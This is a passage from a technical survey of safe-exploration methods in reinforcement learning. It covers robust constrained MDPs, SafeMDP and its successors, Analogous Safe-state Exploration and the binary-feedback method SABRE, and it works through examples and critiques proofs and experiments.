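*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.5. At home, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step. When away, it earns a credit of 1 instead and then returns home. An attempt to leave home succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the total discounted credit must reach a threshold even in the worst case. The total reward is lowest when attempts often succeed, but the total credit is lowest when they rarely do, so no single model is the worst for both.

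Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual at a threshold of 1, but no policy can meet that threshold. An agent that always tries to leave earns a worst-case credit of only 2/9. At a feasible threshold of 1/9, their formulas give best values of 1.700 for the constrained problem and 1.727 for the dual, a much smaller gap of about 0.027. Having a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare does not remove the gap, although it is enough for strong duality in ordinary CMDPs, as *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains.

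Finding algorithms with guarantees has proved difficult. Kitamura and colleagues presented what they described as the first method certain to find a near-optimal policy, but later withdrew the guarantee in an erratum, which reports that finding such a policy is NP-hard even with (s,a)-rectangular sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that even deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, this second result must depend on having several constraints, because with E4's single cost the agent can answer the question by minimising the worst-case cost, as in the escape problem. Finding the most rewarding policy within a single budget may still be hard.

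In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) present a method that reduces the constraint violation while there is one and otherwise improves the reward. They state that it finds a near-optimal policy that satisfies the constraints in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². They assume that the best policy satisfies the constraints with some slack and that the algorithm knows how much. Unless P = NP, this guarantee is compatible with the hardness result only if its assumptions exclude the hard cases. On four small test problems, the method ran about two to six times as fast as Kitamura and colleagues' method.

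Ma and colleagues prove a similar rate for their algorithm, but with an additional error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. The guarantee is therefore weak for barely explored states, whose uncertainty sets are very large.

These results weaken the case for the four solvers that Bossens and Bishop propose:

- **Robust policy gradient.** This method adjusts the policy step by step against the worst model for cost, and its original theory promises only a local optimum. Bossens and Bishop argue that a large enough neural network would reach the global one. But Kitamura and colleagues constructed a problem with just two models in which gradient steps get stuck at a poor policy. Their problem uses separate worst cases for the objective and the cost, so it is not a direct counterexample to E4's version. It does show that the obstacle can lie in the policies themselves, where a larger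 network would not remove it.
- **Robust linear programming.** This is the linear program that E4 can use in the known states. Bossens and Bishop advise against it for unknown ones, where the transitions are uncertain.
- **A dual linear program with conditions for every plausible model.** The printed program maximises a quantity that has only lower limits, so it has no finite solution. Changing it to a minimisation would make the agent plan for the most favourable transitions.
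- **Robust dynamic programming on reward minus priced cost.** The printed equation also picks the most favourable transitions for reward. Correcting this would still leave the problem that Ganguly and colleagues describe, since the worst model for the combined score need not be the worst for cost.

Bossens and Bishop say that no suitable dynamic programming method existed, and they leave a full analysis of the last two proposals to later work. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2025) proves convergence rates for a method that optimises the policy and an adversarial transition model together. The method significantly improved test performance in experiments. It still optimises the Lagrangian, so a duality gap could separate its solution from the best constrained policy.

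Methods without a complete guarantee can still be useful. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also applies a weighted penalty to cost, and estimates values under several sizes of disturbance. Adding this method to three existing algorithms improved both safety and performance on simulated control tasks with noisy observations, actions and dynamics.

### Average cost and single paths

Even a perfect solution to these planning problems would limit only the average cost over possible paths. To limit the cost of individual paths, Bossens and Bishop suggest lowering the budget from d to d − 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the path cost. If the cost distribution is unknown, their limit on the chance of exceeding d is one in ten. It comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of being k standard deviations or more above the mean to at most 1/(1 + k²). Guaranteeing one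 in a thousand this way would require a margin of about 32 standard deviations.

The gridworld's best policy meets the budget even after the margin is subtracted. If 5 per cent of steps end in a collision, independently of one another, the mean cost is 5 and σ is about 1.5. The reduced budget is then about 5.4, which is above the mean cost.

Bossens and Bishop propose √Var_max/(1 − γ) as an upper limit to use when σ is unknown, where Var_max is the largest variance of the cost of a single state and action. This limit is wrong, because path costs also vary with the states the agent reaches. The gridworld agent pushes against a wall forever in one run out of twenty. Each state and action there has a fixed cost, so the proposed limit is zero, but the true σ is about 22.

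A simpler method works without σ but needs a much stricter budget. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that a path costs 10 or more is at most a tenth of its expected cost. A budget of 1 on expected cost therefore keeps that chance to at most 10 per cent, and a budget of 0.01 keeps it to at most 0.1 per cent.

Bossens and Bishop say that a different algorithm is needed if the reduced budget is at most 2c_max, or if exceeding d even once would be catastrophic. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost along a path instead of the total, but this does not necessarily keep every run within the limit. In one of its examples the limit is 0.4, yet the best permitted policy takes an action with a cost of 0.5 four times out of five, because the constraint averages over the policy's random choices. Quantile-constrained methods, which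 Ma and colleagues mention among related work, address the problem more directly by limiting the probability of a high total cost.

### The evidence on E4 in practice

Bossens and Bishop list code availability as "not applicable". A search of arXiv for implementations or tests of E4 finds only their paper, although unpublished code may exist.

Experiments on related methods, such as Henaff's Neural-E3 and Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover, test parts of the idea. Ma and colleagues tested robust planning on a 4 by 6 grid with a short path past hazards and a longer, safer one. They trained a robust and a non-robust algorithm on a floor where every move worked, then made the floor slippery. The robust algorithm had learned the longer path, while the non-robust one had learned the short path, where a slip could break the constraint.

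No one has yet tested the full cycle of exploring, escaping and resting in a single life without resets. The gridworld would be a natural place to start. Even after 1,000 tries of each action, the L1 bound allows the model to put 20 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, so only an experiment could show whether the agent stays within its budget.

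## SafeMDP and its successors: certifying neighbouring states by smoothness

In E4, a state becomes known only after many visits, and the safety of the first visit depends on what the designer could rule out beforehand. Another family of methods lets the agent use observations of nearby states to judge whether a state is safe before entering it. Most of these methods require every state on the agent's path to be safe and to leave the agent a way back, rather than limiting expected cost.

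### Keeping a way back with a chosen probability

Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the agent can get back with probability at least δ, given its beliefs about the environment. On one of their gridworld maps, most of the unexplored terrain lies to the east, but the route back from there crosses an unseen square south of the start. Four of that square's five possible heights leave the route open, so going east is safe with probability 0.8. The agent avoids the east when δ = 1 but goes there when δ is low enough.

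Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. The proof turns a logical formula, such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C), into a route home. In effect, each bracket becomes a row of three doors, one per term, and a door opens only if its term is true. The agent doesn't know which of A, B and C are true, so it must pick one door in each row in advance. Its choices have some chance of working unless two of them contradict each other, such as A in the first row and "not A" in the second. A return policy with any chance of success therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

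Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact return probability with a lower bound that is easy to compute. They average over the possible environments and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. Without the penalty, averaging would be unsafe. Suppose a move home either always works, with probability 0.8, or never works. In the averaged environment, the move works four times out of five, so the agent would count on getting home eventually by trying again. The penalty for each attempt is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the agent expects to make 1.25 attempts, so the penalties total 0.4 and the bound is 0.6. The true probability of return is 0.8, so the bound overstates the chance of failure by a factor of two, as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor for the map with the unseen square.

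To plan, the agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the best bound from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP, which it can do by linear programming as in E4, to find the policy that explores most while keeping the expected bound at δ or above after penalties for uncertain moves on the way out. This policy often chooses at random among several actions, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of those actions.

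The agent replans after every step, and in the pseudocode its current position becomes the new home each time. The probability δ therefore applies to each plan separately, so the risks can add up over a long expedition.

Safe exploration of the Mars terrain was impossible at δ = 1. At δ = 0.90, the explorer reduced the map's uncertainty by 12,660 units, about 65 per cent more than at 0.98. With the averaged environment and no penalty, the explorer did as badly as one that ignored safety. On a 50 by 100 grid, each plan took about 6 seconds to compute at δ = 0.98, against 1.6 seconds without the safety constraint.

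### What one measurement can certify

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, avoids this repeated optimisation by treating only safety as unknown. The agent knows the transitions, which are deterministic, but not the safety value g(s) of each state. It must visit only states where g(s) is at least h, and it can take a noisy measurement of g only at its current state.

The agent can still judge states it has not visited if g is smooth. Turchetta and colleagues assume that g changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety value of a certified state s′, then another state s at distance d(s, s′) must also be safe whenever

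l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

In a corridor of cells one unit apart, with L = 1, if the lower bound at cell 0 is 2 above the threshold, every cell within distance 2 must be safe because g cannot fall by more than 2 over that distance. Suppose the true margins above the threshold are as follows.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g − h | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

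From cell 0, the agent can certify cells 1 and 2. It then measures cell 2, finds a margin of about 1.2, and certifies cell 3. Cell 3's margin of 0.6 is too small to certify anything one unit away, so the agent stops there.

The bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, usually based on the distance between them. After each measurement, the process gives every state an estimated mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The agent then computes the interval μ ± √β · σ, where β controls how cautious it is, and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that state. The lower bound l therefore never falls and the upper bound u never rises, so states never lose their certificates.

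### Which states the agent may enter

A safety value above the threshold is not enough, because the agent might have no safe route to the state or no safe route out of it. The states it may enter form the pessimistic safe set, X⁻, which starts as the safe seed. In each round, a state s joins X⁻ if it meets three conditions:

1. some state s′ already in X⁻ satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h;
2. a single action leads from X⁻ to s (reachability);
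3. from s, the agent can get back to the old X⁻ through states that all meet condition 1 (returnability).

In the corridor, cell 2 meets the first condition in the first round but doesn't join X⁻ until the second round, because it is two moves from the seed.

Returnability matters most on slopes that a rover can descend but not climb. To handle such slopes, Turchetta and colleagues insert an extra state for each move and attach the safety value to the move instead of the position. A rover may be able to reach a crater floor by safe moves, but X⁻ excludes the floor if every way out is too steep.

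SafeMDP's successors also compute an optimistic safe set, X⁺, by the same rules but with the upper bound u in place of l. X⁺ contains states that could still turn out to be safe, but it can exclude a safe state if no measurement from the agent's side can certify it.

To enlarge X⁻, the agent looks for expanders, which are states in X⁻ that would certify at least one new state if their margin equalled its upper bound. Before the agent measures cell 2, that cell's margin could lie between 0 and 2.5. A margin of 2.5 would certify cells 3 and 4, so cell 2 is an expander. The agent takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, measures it and updates all the bounds. It stops when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is at most ε. After the agent measures cell 3, that cell's margin is known to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Even 0.7 is too low to certify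 cell 4, so exploration ends.

### Why the certified states stay safe

The proof is by induction over the rounds. Assume that every interval contains the true value of g. The seed is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state in X⁻ after round t − 1 is safe, and take a state s that meets condition 1 in round t because of some s′ in X⁻. Then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

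The first step uses the limit on how fast g can change, the second uses the interval at s′, and the third is condition 1. So s is safe, and its return route is too, because every state on it also met condition 1. After round t, X⁻ therefore contains only safe states, and the agent can travel between any two of them without entering an unsafe one.

The only source of failure is an interval that misses the true value. Turchetta and colleagues choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals are correct in every state and every round. This single probability covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas E4's safety theorem applies to a single moment.

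### A safe area behind an unsafe belt

In the corridor, cells 5 to 7 are safe, but the agent never reaches them because it would have to cross cell 4, which is 0.3 below the threshold. A bridge from cell 3 to cell 5 wouldn't help, because the agent could not certify cell 5 even with perfect measurements. A cell k steps before cell 4 can have a margin of at most k − 0.3, but certifying cell 5 from that cell would require a margin of at least k + 1.

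An area can also be out of reach even when every cell on the way to it is safe. If cell 4 had a margin of 0.5, the whole corridor would be safe, but the agent would still stop at cell 3 because that cell's margin is less than the possible drop of 1 between neighbours. A finer grid would help, since with cells 0.25 apart, a margin of 0.5 is enough to certify the next two.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, after finitely many measurements, SafeMDP's set X⁻ contains every state that an agent could certify under these limits if it knew g to within ε, and only states that it could certify if it knew g exactly. They call this the most that any algorithm can hope to classify as safe. That holds for algorithms whose only knowledge about unvisited states is the limit on slope. An agent that also knew that cell 6 resembled cell 2, for example, could certify more states.

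### SafeMDP on Mars

The β in the proof is very conservative. It includes the term 300 · log³(t/δ), multiplied by the most information that t measurements can provide about g. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and an information term of only 1, the interval extends about 360 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so an agent using this β would certify almost nothing.

In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so the interval extends only 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the estimates are normally distributed, the true value at a given state falls below this interval about 8 per cent of the time. They describe this as aiming for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process's intervals, without the slope limit, and tuned the process's parameters to get both safety and good exploration. They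 made up for some of this by setting the threshold at 25 degrees, although the simulated rover could climb 30.

The test area measured 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and an inescapable crater in another. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. Turchetta and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm:

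- Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck in a place with no safe way out.
- Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

These comparisons show what each part contributes on one piece of terrain. They don't test the theorem, since the experiment used neither the theorem's β nor its certification rule.

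### SNO-MDP: safety first, then reward

SafeMDP explores without a reward function. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add an unknown reward function, which they estimate with a second Gaussian process. In their algorithm, SNO-MDP, the agent first enlarges X⁻ as SafeMDP does. It then stays inside X⁻ and plans as if each state's reward equalled its upper bound, much as R-MAX does, so it visits states whose reward is either high or uncertain. Since X⁻ is fixed in this second phase, planning within it needs no further safety checks.

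The first phase can waste effort because it continues until the agent has measured g precisely at every expander, even where there is little reward to find. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early-stopping test, ES². The agent assumes that every state in X⁺ is safe, assigns the lowest plausible reward to states in X⁻ and the highest plausible reward to the rest of X⁺, and computes the best plan. If that plan keeps the agent in X⁻ from every starting state in X⁻, further exploration cannot increase the reward, and the second phase begins.

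Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best certified cell pays at least 0.8 per step. It is four moves from the edge of X⁻, and the three cells on the way pay at least 0.2 each. An agent at the edge can count on

0.2 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 · 8 = 6.4

by walking back. If the uncertified cell next to it could pay at most 0.5 per step, moving there and staying would earn at most 5, so exploration stops. If it could pay 0.7, the total might be 7, and exploration goes on. An agent already at the best cell would have no reason to care about a cell that pays 0.7, but the test requires the plan to stay inside from every certified state, including those at the edge.

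A second version, P-ES², gives less weight to uncertified states that are unlikely to be safe. It adds an imaginary dead end with no reward and sends the agent there with the probability that the next state is unsafe. The agent stops exploring sooner, but the near-optimality guarantee no longer holds. Neither test affects safety, because both only determine when the agent stops enlarging X⁻.

Wachi and Sui prove that, after a limited number of steps, the agent's policy under SNO-MDP or ES² is close to the best policy within the states it can certify as safe. Rewards that the agent could reach only by crossing unsafe states therefore do not count as a loss. The bound on the gap also includes the permitted probability of a safety failure multiplied by the largest possible return. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, so a 5 per cent chance of failure adds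 5 to the bound.

Wachi and Sui tested the algorithms on a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain with randomly generated rewards and compared each agent's total reward with that of an agent given full information in advance.

| Method | Share of the fully informed agent's reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
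| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier algorithm that addresses reward and safety together but doesn't guarantee near-optimal reward, earned more reward than the version of SNO-MDP without early stopping. The advantage of the two-phase approach therefore came from ending the first phase early. The totals include reward from the exploration period, so long exploration lowers a method's total.

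### CoLSAFE-MDP: cheaper estimates with a permanent error

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the two phases and the safe sets of SNO-MDP but estimate g and the reward with a local average instead.

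Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which takes the weighted mean of all measurements within a distance λ of a state, called the bandwidth. For each state, the agent stores a running sum of the weighted measurements, the total weight and the total squared weight. A new measurement changes these sums only for states within λ, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. They prove safety by the same induction as for SafeMDP. They need the slope limit L, but not the additional smoothness assumption behind the Gaussian-process bounds.

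The average has an error that more data cannot remove. Measurements from neighbouring states may differ from the value at the state itself by up to Lλ, and if they all differ in the same direction, averaging more of them doesn't help. The half-width of the confidence interval is therefore Lλ plus a term for measurement noise, and only the second part shrinks. With the settings from the experiments (L = 0.08, λ = 1, a noise level of 0.04 and a 5 per cent chance of failure) and 1,600 states, the formula gives

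- 0.35 after one measurement within the bandwidth;
- 0.15 after ten;
- 0.10 after a hundred;
- 0.082 after ten thousand.

The agent must always allow a margin of at least 0.08 below the local average of g. To certify a neighbour one cell away, it must allow another 0.08 for the possible change in g between the cells, so the local average has to exceed the threshold by at least 0.16. In the Mars test, g is minus the tangent of the slope angle, and the limit is 29 degrees. If distances are in cells, the rover can never certify the neighbours of ground with an average slope above about 21.5 degrees, however often it measures that ground.

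The error also limits the reward guarantee. The final policy is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best, where β̄ is a target half-width that must be greater than Lλ. With γ = 0.99, this bound is more than 16, while the largest possible return is 100 if rewards are at most 1. Unlike the proof for SafeMDP, this proof does not show that the certified set includes everything an agent could certify, so "best" is safest to read as the best policy within the states that CoLSAFE-MDP certifies.

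Reducing the bandwidth to λ = 0.1 would lower the permanent part of the error to 0.008, but the agent could no longer pool measurements from neighbouring cells and would have to measure each cell more often. Murali and colleagues suggest adapting the bandwidth, or using separate slope limits for different areas, as future work.

One experiment compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES² on a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain in which about a sixth of the cells were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time for exploration and 35 seconds for the second phase, compared with 10.73 and 76 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP committed no safety violations, while SNO-MDP committed one during exploration. The mean reward of the learned policy was 0.981 for CoLSAFE-MDP and 0.567 for SNO-MDP.

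The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certifies nearly three times as many states as SNO-MDP (1,979 versus 674). But the grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 are safe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct cells certified. The ratio cannot be interpreted without knowing what was counted.

The single violation is weak evidence against SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues had to change its settings to reproduce the earlier results, and SNO-MDP had no violations in Wachi and Sui's Mars test. On 20 by 20 artificial grids, neither method violated the constraint and both found similar rewards.

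The speed advantage is more convincing, because it follows from how the two estimators work. On the artificial grids, CoLSAFE-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 rounds. However, Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the method is more conservative and needs more rounds to expand the safe set. For a real rover, the extra rounds could matter more than the computing time. By Moldovan and Abbeel's figures, the Mars Science Laboratory rover covers about 20 metres in 16.6 minutes at top speed, or 50 seconds per metre. Saving ten seconds of computation would not offset the time needed to drive one extra metre, although the saving would grow on longer missions and on slower processors.

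### When moves can go wrong

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP all rely on moves that never fail. If the rover may skid, the state it is heading for can be safe while the one next to it is not. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow random moves, provided the agent knows the probability of each outcome. (Random moves with unknown probabilities are harder, because the agent must also learn where it might end up.)

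On a finite set of states, they adapt both conditions on movement. A target qualifies for safe arrival only if every possible outcome of the moves towards it is safe and leaves a way back. For safe return, the agent starts with all the states that pass the smoothness test and removes those from which it cannot head home without risking a step outside the set. Each removal may leave other states without a safe way home, so the agent repeats the check until there are no more states to remove. Suppose a move home from a ledge sometimes slides the rover into a gully. If the gully has no safe way out, the agent removes it. The agent must then remove the ledge too, unless another action avoids the slide, along with any state whose only way home could end on the ledge.

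From every state that remains, the agent can keep trying to return home without leaving the set. If each attempt has at least a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of fifty failures in a row is at most about 0.5 per cent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent therefore gets home eventually with probability 1. This requirement is stricter than Moldovan and Abbeel's δ. If every move carried even a tiny risk of disaster, no new state would qualify.

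Shinde and colleagues tested this version in eight simulated landscapes with hazards such as craters. The robot reached its intended cell on only 35 per cent of moves and otherwise landed in one of two diagonal cells. The baseline was a goal-directed successor of SafeMDP that assumes reliable moves, modified to check its next intended state and replan if necessary. In 80 trials, Safe Stochastic Explorer always reached the goal and never entered an unsafe state. The baseline reached the goal in 35 per cent of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65 per cent. Even with no failures in 80 trials, Safe Stochastic Explorer's true failure rate could be as high as about 4 per cent.

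The method guarantees less in continuous spaces. Shinde and colleagues model the noise as Gaussian, which gives every landing point some probability, so the agent cannot require all outcomes to be safe. Instead, it estimates the mean and spread of the safety value over the landing points and requires a cautious bound on that value to stay on the safe side of the threshold. They also drop the return condition, so the robot can get stuck.

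Over 425 runs, this version violated the safety limit in 6.8 per cent of cases, reached the goal in 70 per cent, and did neither in about 23 per cent. The baseline violated the limit in 49.8 per cent of its runs and reached the goal in 42 per cent. Shinde and colleagues attribute their method's failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian-process parameters. When they let the robot become gradually less cautious whenever it ran out of targets, success rose to 88 per cent and violations to 9.9 per cent.

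They then applied the continuous method to a robot arm that must push past objects without tipping any by more than 18 degrees. The objects look alike but differ in mass and balance. The arm records safety in terms of its position relative to each object, so its data remain useful after the object has moved. In 55 simulated trials, it reached the other side of the table in 82 per cent and tipped an object too far in 3.6 per cent. The baseline reached the other side in 36 per cent and tipped an object too far in 51 per cent. When the method assumed noisier moves, the arm tipped no object too far and succeeded in 76 per cent of trials.

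Shinde and colleagues assumed a noise level in these trials rather than using a known probability. Their random motion represented physical properties that the robot didn't know, and the noise level they chose determined how cautious the robot was.

They also tried the method on a real Franka arm with a spatula attached, which had to get past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and packing foam. It succeeded whether the cans were spread out or close together, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but a test with two arrangements and a baseline that ignored safety gives little idea of how often the method would fail.

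## Analogous Safe-state Exploration: learning about a state from similar ones

SafeMDP and its successors require the agent to know where each action leads, or at least how likely each outcome is. In Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, actions may have random outcomes, and the agent has to learn their probabilities itself. Trying every action would be too dangerous, so the agent learns from similar actions in states where a mistake does no harm.

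### What the designer supplies

ASE certifies state-action pairs as safe, instead of states, because a state can have both a harmless action and a fatal one. A negative reward marks a pair as dangerous, and the agent knows the rewards in advance. The designer supplies three more inputs.

The first is an initial safe set of state-action pairs. Every state that a pair in the set can lead to must have at least one action whose pair is also in the set, so the agent can keep acting forever without leaving the set.

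The second is an analogy function, which compares two pairs, (s, a) and (s̃, ã). It matches each next state s′ of the first pair with a counterpart α(s′) for the second, and gives a number Δ such that

Σ_s′ | P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã) | ≤ Δ.

If Δ is 0, the two actions behave identically once the next states are relabelled, while a Δ of 2 means the comparison gives no information. A designer could let Δ grow with the distance between states, which would be a smoothness assumption like SafeMDP's, but analogous pairs can also be far apart. For example, two icy patches at opposite ends of a map may resemble each other more than either resembles the gravel beside it.

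The third is a number τ, a lower limit on the probability of any outcome that can happen. Without it, no finite number of tries could rule out a very rare fall.

Suppose the agent has tried (s̃, ã) often enough that its estimate is within L1 distance ψ of the true transition probabilities. By the triangle inequality, the same estimate with relabelled next states is within ψ + Δ of the true probabilities for (s, a). The agent uses the analogue with the smallest ψ + Δ, which may be (s, a) itself once the agent has tried it often enough.

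### A bridge beside a pit

Suppose a robot starts in a large room whose only exit is a narrow bridge with a pit on either side. A charging point on the far side gives a reward. The robot initially treats three outcomes of a step as possible: it moves one cell ahead, stays where it is, or veers into a cell beside its target. Veering is harmless in the middle of the room but fatal on the bridge. In fact, the robot moves ahead three times out of four, stays where it is the rest of the time, and never veers.

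The designer sets τ = 0.2 and, because the room and the bridge have the same floor, Δ = 0.02 for steps in the two places. The robot practises in the middle of the room and never veers. The error in its estimate for the bridge is then at most ψ + 0.02. Once this bound falls below τ/2 = 0.1, the interval around the estimate is too narrow to contain both 0 and 0.2, so ASE treats the set of possible outcomes as settled.

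The robot therefore needs a ψ below 0.08. By the L1 formula used earlier for E4, with three outcomes and a 0.1 per cent chance of error, this takes about 2,800 practice steps. By direct calculation, 35 steps are enough if none of them veers. If steps onto the bridge veered at least 20 per cent of the time, steps in the room would veer at least 18 per cent of the time, and the chance of seeing no veer in 35 tries would be less than 0.1 per cent.

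After its practice, the robot knows that a step onto the bridge will either take it there or leave it in the doorway, although it has never made that step. To certify the step, the robot must also have a safe action to take on the bridge and a way back. Steps off the bridge have the same analogue in the room, so the robot can certify the steps out and back together.

In general, the agent starts with every harmless pair whose outcomes are settled. It then removes any pair that

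- it cannot reach from the current safe set through the remaining pairs;
- has no sure way back to that set;
- might lead to a state where no remaining pair is available.

The agent repeats this check until nothing changes, as Safe Stochastic Explorer does. The remaining pairs join the safe set, and the agent can try them to learn about similar pairs further out.

If the practice steps had veered a quarter of the time, the robot would have learned that veering is possible and ruled out the step onto the bridge. An ASE agent can learn that a move is dangerous without making it, whereas an E4 agent learns about an action only by taking it.

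### Practising only what the task needs

SafeMDP enlarges its safe set wherever it can, whereas ASE starts from an optimistic plan for earning reward. The plan may use any state-action pair that the agent has not yet ruled out, and it assumes the most favourable transitions that the agent's estimates allow. If the plan stays within the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent identifies the uncertified pairs at the edge of the safe set that block the plan, and practises analogous pairs inside the set that it hasn't tried often enough. If a blocking pair lacks a certified way back, the agent also practises analogues of the moves on the return route.

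Suppose the room also has an icy corner, and a door beyond it leads to an empty cellar. Practising on ice would let the robot certify the route to the cellar, but its plan for reaching the charger doesn't cross ice, so it ignores the corner. If practice shows that the bridge is unsafe, the robot computes a new plan. If that plan goes through the cellar, the robot starts practising on the ice.

SNO-MDP's early-stopping test decides only when to stop enlarging the safe set, while ASE decides at each stage which part of it to enlarge.

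### What ASE guarantees

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is both safe and PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC-MDP algorithm takes at most a polynomial number of poor steps, meaning steps at which its policy is worth over ε less than the best policy from the same state. The polynomial depends on quantities such as the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Poor steps may come at any time, so the agent need not detect when it has finished learning.

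ASE's performance is measured against the best safe policy from the agent's current state. E3's guarantee also starts from the current state, but in E3 that state may be a trap, whereas ASE's agent enters only states from which it can return.

The safety proof uses the same induction as SafeMDP's. If all the estimates are within their stated errors and the analogies are correct, each new state-action pair leads only to states with a certified action. The guarantee covers an infinite run because the agent stops updating its estimate for a pair after a fixed number of tries, m. At most S · A · m estimates therefore have to be right, which keeps the total chance of error bounded.

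Near-optimality has stricter requirements than safety. Each state-action pair that the agent needs at the edge must have a close enough analogue inside the safe set, with Δ at most τ/4. A smaller τ also requires more practice. Halving both τ and Δ halves the permitted ψ, which takes four times as many tries.

Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with existing methods, including R-MAX, on small simulated problems such as a grid world with dangerous squares. They report that directing exploration towards the task significantly improved sample efficiency. In such tests, the researchers write both the environment and the analogies, so the analogies can be exactly right. The results support the algorithm's way of exploring, but they do not show how often a designer could supply correct analogies for a real machine.

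### When the analogies are wrong or missing

Suppose someone has waxed the bridge. A step onto it now succeeds half the time, fails to move the robot a quarter of the time, and veers a quarter of the time. The true L1 difference from a step in the room is 0.5, but the designer has declared it to be 0.02. The robot practises in the room, certifies the bridge as safe, and has a one in four chance of falling on its first step onto it. Further practice in the room cannot reveal the mistake.

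A designer can check part of the analogy function. If the agent's estimates for two analogous pairs inside the safe set differ by more than Δ plus the errors of both estimates, the declared Δ is too small. Passing this check does not guarantee that Δ is large enough on the bridge, where the agent has no data.

An overcautious choice of Δ can slow exploration or stop it. With Δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 7,200 practice steps instead of 2,800. With Δ = 0.1, the total error can never fall below 0.1, so the robot stays in the room forever. It also stays there if the designer supplies no analogies, or if every useful analogue is also outside the safe set.

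### SABRE: asking which actions are safe

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, by Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), objects that ASE is limited to settings where such analogies are available. Their algorithm, SABRE, learns which actions are safe from a labelling oracle, in practice usually a person, who says whether an action in a given state is safe. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's possessions. It is easier for an owner to recognise these mistakes than to write a rule for them or give each one a safety score.

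The robot asks its questions between episodes, so nobody has to watch it in real time. It can ask only about states it has already observed, since it may not know which other states exist.

SABRE must be given a class of candidate safety rules that contains the true one, and a policy that is safe in every state, such as standing still, ending the episode or handing control to an expert. The robot can follow this policy wherever a random move lands it, even if it doesn't know which other actions are safe there. SABRE therefore doesn't need ASE's checks on outcomes and return routes.

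Suppose the candidate rules are "driving forward is safe at least c metres from the stairs", with c between 0 and 2. One metre away, some rules permit driving forward and others forbid it, so this state is in the region of disagreement. The robot stands still and asks its owner about the state afterwards. If the owner answers "safe", every rule with c above 1 is eliminated, and the region shrinks to the metre nearest the stairs. If the robot could always ask about the midpoint, eight questions would locate c to within a centimetre.

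A numerical safety score would be more informative than a yes or no answer. If the safety value were linear in distance, a robot could fit a line to noisy scores and extrapolate to distances it had never observed. A yes or no answer far from the boundary doesn't show how far away the boundary is.

### How SABRE looks for questions

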